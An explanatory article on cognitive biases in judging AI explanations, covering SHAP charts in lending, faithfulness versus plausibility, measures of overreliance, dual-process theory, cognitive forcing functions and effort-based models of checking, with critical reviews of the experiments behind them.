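# Cognitive biases in judging explanations of AI models

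## What explanation tools show and what their users must judge

Cognitive biases in judging explanations of AI models are systematic errors people make when they read an account of a model's output and decide what to believe about it. An explanation tool is software that produces such an account. Some tools explain a single output (a local explanation), and others describe how the model behaves overall (a global explanation). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA, the US military's research agency, emphasizes this difference. Most of the evidence on these biases comes from experiments in which people make decisions with an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation.

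Lending is a typical case. A US lender that declines an application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them, as *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes, so banks have a practical use for software that turns a model's score into reasons. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, contains a chart for one applicant whom a model classed as bad credit. The chart starts at 0.70, the model's average score for "good credit", and ends at 0.32, this applicant's score. It marks in red the features of the application that raised the score and in blue those that lowered it. A companion chart for "bad credit" goes from 0.30 to 0.68.

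A loan officer can see from a chart which features lowered an applicant's score the most. Judging whether to act on the score is harder, and the answer depends partly on where the chart came from.

### Four forms of explanation

The credit chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. The tool behind it is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect on the prediction as features join the calculation in every possible order, a rule that game theorists devised for sharing a payoff among players. The contributions add up:

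model's output = average output + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature *n*

For the loan applicant, the contributions sum to −0.38. The units vary from chart to chart. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) works through a chart for a person whom a model expected to earn less than $50,000 a year. The longest bar stands for capital gains, of which the person had none, and the chart ends at −6.75. That value is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% that the person earns more, so a reader who takes the bars for percentage points will badly misread the chart.

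Some models are designed to be simple enough to read without a separate tool. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds together one curve per feature, so its user can plot the entire effect of a feature such as age on the prediction. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) compared a GAM tool with SHAP in *Interpreting Interpretability*.

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image or word of a text according to the tool's score for how much it influenced the output. Written reasons are justifications that a language model generates in ordinary sentences. In *Show me the evidence*, for example, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave a model a claim, two documents and three worked examples, and had it explain its own verdict of true or false.

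### The prediction, the model and the tool

The loan officer has to judge the model's prediction of whether this applicant will fail to repay. Someone at the bank has to judge whether the model scores people on grounds that hold beyond the training data and that the law allows. Someone also has to judge whether the features to which the tool gives the longest bars are the ones that moved the score from 0.70 to 0.32.

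These judgements can differ for the same applicant. A model that relies on postcodes may be right about this person and still be unfit for use. If SHAP gives the postcode a long blue bar, the tool has worked well, since it has exposed a bad model. If the score depends on the postcode but the chart gives it no bar, both the model and the explanation are faulty, yet the chart looks acceptable to the officer. A sound model can also be wrong about an individual. Even if 0.68 is a well-calibrated probability of default, 32 in 100 such applicants would repay.

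People do not easily separate their judgement of an explanation from their judgement of the model. Kaur and colleagues asked 197 data scientists to rate, on separate seven-point scales, how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable and that the model was reasonable. All the charts explained the same model, but about half the participants saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants rated the model lower than those who saw the true charts, while ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly. Anyone who assumed the charts described the model accurately would naturally find fault with the model, and nothing on the screen told participants that the charts might be wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one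 already believes, can further blur the two judgements when a chart matches the reader's own idea of who repays loans.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed, while its plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two, and warned of a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as also independent of whether the model's prediction is right.

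Kaur and colleagues' materials contain an example of each property without the other. In US census data, the researchers overwrote the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as an analyst might when filling in missing values. The model learnt to predict high incomes at 38, so the spike there in the GAM's curve for age is faithful. It is not plausible, because turning 38 doesn't raise people's pay. The charts with rearranged names were plausible but not faithful, because the names on the bars were wrong. One participant read in them that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

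Of the two, the sensible-looking chart is probably the more dangerous. A spike at 38 at least invites a question.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that even a careful reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. People who rate an explanation's quality are therefore rating its plausibility. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a saliency map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would rise, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

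Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the model itself. A researcher can delete the words that a saliency map ranks highest and see whether the output changes, then delete the lowest-ranked words and see whether it stays the same. Both these tests and the explanation tools rest on assumptions. The tests may assume, for instance, that each word contributes independently of the others. Exact SHAP values take too long to compute for most models, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the general-purpose version of SHAP approximates them by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear. In a loan application, though, income and loan size are rarely independent.

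Models that are readable by design look safer, and a GAM's curve has a strong claim to be faithful because it is part of the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg still wanted researchers to verify each such claim. Their example was attention weights, the internal numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another. Some researchers had treated these as ready-made explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any method would be faithful in every case, and asked for measures of how faithful a method is. Researchers have not yet settled on such measures. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use different stand-ins for faithfulness, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

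### Counting reliance

Most experiments leave faithfulness aside and study what people do with the system's advice. In this work, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, took this distinction from earlier research on automation and showed that studies of explanations had blurred it. Some of those studies measured the share of cases in which people followed the system and reported it as "trust".

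Overreliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on the misuse and disuse of automation. Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that a model or tool is more reliable than it is.

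In a typical experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants took the role of the loan officer, accepting or rejecting eight loan requests for practice and then eight more. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and one group also saw the SHAP-style contribution of each attribute. The experimenters know the right answer to every case, so they can sort decisions by whether the AI was right.

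Take 100 cases with two possible answers. The AI is right in 80 of them, and the person decides as follows.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Underreliance is 4/80, or 5%, and overreliance is 14/20, or 70%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the joint accuracy of person and AI is (76 + 6)/100, or 82%.

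The person accepted 14 of the AI's 20 errors, and joint accuracy stayed high only because the AI seldom errs. A manager who saw only the 82% might miss this and be satisfied, since the AI alone would score 80%. If the same person accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right half the time, joint accuracy would fall to 62.5%. The rate of agreement is no better as a guide. This person agrees with the AI in 90 cases out of 100, but so would someone who accepted all 80 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and that person's joint accuracy would be 90%.

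The 70% can include mistakes the person would have made without the AI. Suppose the person, before seeing any advice, had already chosen the wrong option in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI erred, and stuck with it. In those cases the AI only repeated the person's mistake. In the other 10, the person began with the right answer and gave it up in 4, so the advice did damage only in those 4. To see this difference, experimenters must ask for a decision both before and after the advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) does this, with participants first judging whether each applicant was creditworthy from a profile of 11 features.

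Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this design in 2023. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong, here 6 of 10. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, which limits how well the counts apply to real loan officers.

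The overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise without people catching more of the AI's errors, so it can be misleading on its own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

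### Why a trust score is not enough

Asking people whether they trust the system takes less work than this counting. The questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) has six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. The score describes an attitude to the system as a whole, so it cannot separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. The person in the worked example might choose 6 for every statement, and so might someone who accepted the same 76 right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones, for a joint accuracy of 94%.

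Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported high trust in human experts, whom they seldom consulted, and low trust in AI systems, on which they relied heavily. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on a system for reasons such as saving time or reducing their workload. Low trust can also be appropriate, as when a model is biased. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested several kinds of chart on seven loan scenarios with biased models and reports that better comprehension went with lower trust.

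Trust scores give some information about how people use an AI's explanations. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 208 crowd workers, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while people who trusted it less relied on the underlying documents.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest warning against using the score as a substitute. Sixty-five participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI. They saw a different type of explanation in each half of the session: a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised, or four photographs of meals that it treated as similar. They trusted the AI more with the lists (3.68 on a five-point scale) than with the photographs (3.44).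 When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. The question had only two possible answers, so they followed the AI's wrong advice 52% of the time with the lists and 37% with the photographs. When the AI was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

The sample is small, and the AI was wrong on only six of 24 meals, so each person saw only about three errors with each type of explanation. However, the researchers report the same main results from a nearly identical repeat of the study. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people accepted the AI's answer to avoid the effort of working through the ingredient lists. Their suspicion fits dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking.

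## Fast and slow judgement of explanations

Dual-process theory is a family of theories. In the best-known version, set out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman (2011) calls fast thinking System 1 and slow thinking System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. In their account, a fast process supplies a default answer, which stands unless slow thinking intervenes. As Bago and De Neys (2017) describe this standard sequence, slow thinking may or may not follow the first answer, and may or may not correct it.

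Psychologists developed these theories to explain errors in reasoning and social judgement, long before anyone showed a SHAP chart to a loan officer. Applied to the officer, the sequence runs like this:

1. She glances at the chart and takes in a few cues. There is an explanation, it looks technical, it is easy to read, and its longest bar stands for missed payments, which she would have blamed too.
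2. The cues leave her with an impression that the model is right, and with a sense of how sure she is. Psychologists call this sense the feeling of rightness.
3. If the feeling is strong, she accepts the score and opens the next application. If it is weak, or if something on the chart conflicts with what she knows, she starts to think.
4. Her slow thinking may test the explanation, for instance by comparing this applicant with one whom the model approved. It may also do no more than find reasons for her first impression.

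The idea of a "feeling of rightness" comes from *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook, 2011), which studied four kinds of reasoning problem. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. Answers that came easily felt more right. If ease of reading adds to this feeling, a tidy chart might lead people to stop questioning an explanation sooner. However, the participants were rating their own answers to logic problems, so applying the findings to someone else's explanation is an analogy.

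Evans and Wason (1976) showed that people can use slow thinking to justify an answer they already have. In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, they gave people a supposed solution to a logic problem and asked them to explain why it was correct. People readily justified wrong solutions. Someone who has just read an AI's answer is in much the same position.

### Making people think before they accept

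If people accept bad advice because they don't engage in slow thinking, an interface that makes them do so should reduce overreliance. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In an interface, the term covers any feature that makes the user think before accepting the model's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 US crowd workers, as a follow-up to the earlier experiment on photographs of meals.

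Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four substitutes, with an estimate of the carbohydrate saved and the flavour match for each. In a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and proposed replacing an ingredient that contained little.

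With the simple explanations, participants saw all this at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing functions withheld it at first. One hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button. Another asked for a decision first and let the participant revise it after seeing the advice. The third displayed a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds. Each person worked through 12 scored meals with each of two designs, though for some people one of the two sets had no AI. The results for the meals the AI got wrong were as follows.

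| | Simple explanations | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on which ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI on the whole decision | 30% | 26% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient and chose the best substitute | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The fall from 64% to 48% is the main evidence that forcing functions reduce overreliance. On the whole decision, the difference between 30% and 26% could easily be due to chance. People without AI did better on these meals than both other groups.

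Over all the meals, forcing functions gave no advantage. Participants made the best choice 33% of the time with them and 35% with simple explanations. Taken with the table, these averages imply that participants did slightly worse with forcing functions when the AI was right, making the best choice about 41% of the time instead of 46%.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both differences. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. That claim relies on correlations showing that participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong.

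The drop in overreliance is consistent with the forcing functions having prompted slow thinking, but the designs could also have caused it in other ways. Participants who never clicked the button did not see the wrong suggestion, and those who had already committed to an answer may have just stuck to it. The 30-second wait avoids both problems, although participants could look away until the time was up. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show which account is correct. Later researchers have tried other forcing functions, including explanations that show only part of the AI's reasons.

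### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems designed to separate fast thinking from slow thinking. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The preprint reports three experiments with 1,372 people, including an additional online sample. Each person solved seven problems, mostly with a chatbot (GPT-4o) available beside the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

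The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, 14 points fewer (15 in the abstract). They consulted it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

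Like any overreliance rate, the 79.8% figure can include mistakes that people would have made anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people without it already got 54.2% of the problems wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm, but that average includes problems on which people never opened the chat. If all the harm came from the 53% of problems on which they opened it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points.

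Every answer came with a rationale, so the experiments measure their combined influence. Perhaps people would have followed the answer "ten cents" just as often without a rationale.

Shaw and Nave conclude that dual-process theory needs a third system. Their System 3 is automated reasoning outside the brain, which a person can check, draw on or simply adopt. They call uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

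That distinction is useful, but the case for a third system is weak. Systems 1 and 2 are ways of thinking, whereas a chatbot is a source of advice. Accuracy would rise and fall in the same way if people consulted a colleague or the answers at the back of a textbook. In Shaw and Nave's own scheme, surrender starts with a moment of intuition, which sounds a lot like a fast judgement about whether to believe a source.

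Their way of counting surrender also doesn't distinguish careful from uncritical acceptance. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, following its answer counted as surrender (73.2% of cases) and overriding it with the right answer counted as offloading (19.7%). A participant who worked through the rationale line by line and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered.

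The third experiment, with 450 people, comes closer to testing whether people were thinking. Some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus entry into a lottery, and learnt immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave stress that participants were still much more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. But even careful checkers would show some gap, because a right answer helps anyone who cannot solve the problem alone. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of trying harder from the effect of learning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

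### Advice with and without an explanation

Measuring what an explanation adds requires a comparison group that gets the same advice without one. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice came with a SHAP explanation for 102 participants and without one for the other 98. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs to make half its advice wrong. They compared each person's judgements before and after the advice and counted harmful switches, in which someone gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants made about one harmful switch each on average.

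Matschak and colleagues expected explanations to have two opposing effects. An explanation that conflicts with a person's own judgement could prompt slow thinking, but it could also make the AI seem competent, which gives the person a reason to skip that thinking. Their statistical model fits this idea. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

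However, the researchers randomised only the explanations. They asked about transparency, competence and responsibility after the task, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had just taken its advice several times. The randomised comparison gives little support, since seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with the number of harmful switches, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither kind of thinking, and they use dual-process theory only to interpret the results.

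### People who enjoy thinking

If slow thinking protects people from bad advice, people who like to think should do better. This tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking is called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a four-item questionnaire, split participants at the median score, and concluded that forcing functions benefited the high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, high scorers made the best overall choice 2% of the time with simple explanations and 11% with forcing functions. For low scorers, the figures were 3% and 6%, a difference that could be chance.

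That conclusion is less certain than it looks. Both groups improved by about the same amount at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% right among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The researchers tested each group separately, and finding a significant result in only one group is not evidence that the groups differ. With simple explanations, high scorers followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions about the ingredient than low scorers did (77% against 50%), while low scorers made more mistakes of their own.

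Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, a chatbot's wrong answers misled people with a high need for cognition somewhat less than others. They were more likely to override the chatbot and find the right answer. In the first experiment, however, they also opened the chat less often, which may explain much of their advantage. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting a wrong answer. Trust in AI predicted how much people were misled far more strongly than need for cognition did.

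In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) report nearly the opposite. They reanalysed two of their own studies, one on loan applications and one on job applications, with 242 participants in total. Originally, need for cognition had no overall effect on accuracy in the loan study, and high scorers in the hiring study followed the AI's wrong answers as much as other participants did. The reanalysis looked at decisions where the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, and compared feature attributions for the case at hand with general summaries of the model. With attributions, low scorers copied the AI less and high scorers copied it more. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more deeply with an explanation and then rationalise the AI's answer.

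This result is what we would expect if people used slow thinking to support a first impression, but the evidence is weak, with only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The percentages in the paper's text also don't match its regression table. In the text, copying fell from about 28% to 11% among low scorers and rose from 17% to 24% among high scorers. The table implies rates between about 62% and 81% for the hiring task, though both changes go in the same direction as in the text.

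The AI's displayed confidence had a clearer effect in the same data. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person decided correctly. People can take in a confidence figure at a glance, so this effect would fit fast judgement. But the cases on which the AI was confident may also have been easier for people to judge by themselves.

### Objections to the theory

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Theorists attach a long list of features to each system, and Evans (2008) found these lists remarkably consistent across theories. That agreement doesn't establish that the features occur together in people, and Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Mythical Number Two* that they often don't. For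 example, an experienced loan officer's judgement has features from both lists if she reads a SHAP chart quickly and with little effort, but also on purpose and fully aware of what she is looking for.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) raised a different objection in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, arguing that intuition and deliberation can use the same rules. For example, a loan officer may apply the rule that missed payments predict default as a hunch or as written policy, and the rule is equally good or bad either way. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer wanted research on how people select a rule and whether it suits the situation.

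Evans and Stanovich replied to five such criticisms in a 2013 paper. They objected that critics had treated dual-process theories as a single generic theory, but granted that some of the arguments had force against some of the theories. They defended a narrower claim, that slow thinking depends on working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about. It also allows people to reason about hypothetical situations. This kind of thinking is usually slow, but Evans and Stanovich do not define it by its speed.

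*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the paper, objects that Evans and Stanovich bring back distinctions they had earlier rejected, and that their model resembles the single-process one they oppose. Another commentary, *A Case Study* (2013), observes that dual-process theories have changed along with the evidence and methods. These revisions are to the theorists' credit, but they also make the theories harder to refute.

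In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects two assumptions often attached to it. The first is that intuition cannot produce some answers, typically the correct ones. Bago and De Neys had already tested this by having people answer reasoning problems under a tight deadline while a second task occupied their working memory, then letting them reconsider. Many people gave the correct answer at the first attempt.

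The second assumption concerns the switch from fast to slow thinking. If only slow thinking can reach the right answer, nothing can conflict with a wrong first impression until slow thinking has begun, so a conflict between the two cannot trigger the switch. De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce several answers at once, and that people switch to slow thinking when these answers compete and leave them uncertain. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, reply that dual-process theorists abandoned the first assumption long ago. They also point out that the uncertainty De Neys describes is much like the opposite of a feeling of rightness.

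Most of this does not affect the sequence of steps described for the loan officer. The sequence requires a first impression, some sense of how good that impression is, and sometimes further thought, but not two separate systems in the brain. We do have to drop the assumption that quick judgements are the bad ones, because an auditor who has read hundreds of SHAP charts may see at once that a bar is in the wrong place.

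### Which process ran?

Experimenters who study explanations usually see only what people decided and how long they took, which doesn't show what kind of thinking they used. People who respond quickly may have ignored the explanation, or they may be practised readers who checked it in two seconds, while those who respond slowly may have tested it carefully, searched for supporting reasons or been interrupted.

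Wrong acceptances are just as ambiguous. The person may not have read the explanation, may have decided that checking was not worth the time, or may already have held the same wrong view. They may also have thought hard and found nothing wrong, which could easily happen with the charts whose feature names Kaur and colleagues had rearranged. Before-and-after answers like those Matschak and colleagues collected identify only the people who were wrong from the start.

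A time limit is a more direct test, since it leaves less room for slow thinking. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, which suggests that slow thinking had been helping. But participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Perhaps few of them had been checking even when they had the time. The limit did make it less common for people to correct the chatbot's wrong answers. In the pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure overrode a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit, and more of their overrides ended in a different wrong answer. A time limit also leaves people less time to read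 and type, and the researchers scored unanswered problems as errors, so some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with reasoning.

Matschak and colleagues recommend that future studies track eye and mouse movements. This would at least identify people who never looked at the explanation. A long look would still be hard to interpret, because someone testing a chart and someone collecting reasons to believe it may look at the same bars for the same length of time.

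## The effort of checking an explanation

According to dual-process theory, people accept an answer unchecked when slow thinking fails to correct their first impression. On a rival view, they choose not to check because testing an explanation takes time and effort and often changes nothing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues took this idea from behavioural economics and tested it on AI explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, posted in 2022.

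The idea fits on one line:

value of a strategy = chance of a right answer × reward − effort

If a right answer is worth 1 and effort is measured on the same scale, accepting every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth about 0.80, because it takes almost no effort. Checking that raises accuracy to 95% is worthwhile only if the effort is less than 0.15. If the AI were right 94% of the time, checking to the same standard would be worthwhile only if the effort were less than 0.01. If people weigh effort this way, they will check least when errors are rare, because they have less to gain.

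Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. That person does best to accept when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

The penalty is the amount deducted for a wrong answer. With a reward of 1 and no penalty, the rule gives the same limit of 0.15. If the penalty were also 1, solving the case would be worth up to 0.30 of effort.

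By this rule, a rational person who knows both accuracies will sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues suggest addressing this by changing people's incentives rather than by training them or improving the explanations. But their model leaves out checking the explanation, which might take much less effort than solving the case. It also counts only the decision maker's own gains and losses. For example, a loan officer who accepts a wrong score to save ten minutes may lose nothing, even though the applicant is denied a loan.

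### When an explanation saves effort

When people can check an explanation, its effect depends on how much effort the alternatives take. In the invented cases below, the AI is right 80% of the time, and people are right 95% of the time whether they solve the case alone or check the explanation.

| | Accept | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, clear explanation | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
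| Hard task, clear explanation | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Hard task, laborious explanation | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 |

In the easy task, people would have found the right answer anyway, so the explanation doesn't reduce overreliance. In the hard task, a clear explanation makes checking the best option, but when the explanation takes a lot of work to follow, people accept whatever the AI suggests.

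The effort of checking has to include correcting any error that turns up. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a mathematical model of how reliance develops, counts both reading the explanation and correcting errors. In the hard task, the AI is wrong one time in five and solving a case takes an effort of 0.30, so corrections add 0.06 on average. That leaves only 0.04 of the total checking effort of 0.10 for reading the explanation.

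Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 US crowd workers. Participants had to decide which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. Mazes need no special knowledge, and the researchers could set the difficulty by changing the size, from 10 × 10 squares (easy) to 25 × 25 (medium) and 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but gave them some practice with feedback first.

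One type of explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, and another listed the moves in words ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so a careful reader could find a fault in every bad explanation.

The first study tested 340 people on mazes, comparing a highlighted route to no explanation. Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. In hard mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. The researchers had also predicted less overreliance in medium mazes but found no clear reduction.

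The researchers also predicted that explanations would make no difference in easy mazes. They report this as confirmed, but the evidence is weak. Their statistical model estimated the effect in hard mazes at 1.74. For easy mazes, the plausible range was −1.68 to 2.17, so the effect there could have been just as large.

In the second study, 170 more people saw written routes. They accepted more wrong answers than the people who had seen highlights, in both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference between written routes and no explanation, as the model predicts for explanations that take a lot of effort to check.

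In a small third study, the highlighted route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. The study had only 15 participants, who each saw three wrong answers. The method also has little practical use, because software that could mark its own errors would not need a person to find them.

In the fourth study, 114 people each solved some hard mazes for one cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance.

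The last study estimated how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written ones. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

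Paying people to think can also backfire. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's advice, under three payment schemes that each paid up to £1.80. One group earned six pence for each right answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more whenever they chose to solve an image themselves and got it right. A third could earn a six-pence bonus for solving an image themselves correctly, but only when the AI's confidence was low. This selective bonus reduced overreliance and improved joint performance, whereas the bonus on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money. Since participants saw the AI's confidence but no explanation, the experiment supports only the reward side of the model.

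### Answers that are quick to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Fok and Weld compare the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may require an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

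A loan officer can't use a SHAP chart, or any other explanation, to check on the day of the decision whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld think the AI's answer is hard to verify in most tasks, whatever the form of explanation.

They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to these decisions, because a route that reaches the exit is right even if the AI found it in some other way. But their argument applies only to decisions about single cases. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model will work on next year's applicants still needs a faithful account of what the model computes.

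To support their theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks with verifiable explanations, people and the AI together did better than either alone. These were the mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive rationales. Of the other 24 tasks, which included lending decisions with feature attributions, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but they also showed one when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

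The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. They also had to make a yes-or-no judgment about something they describe as a matter of degree.

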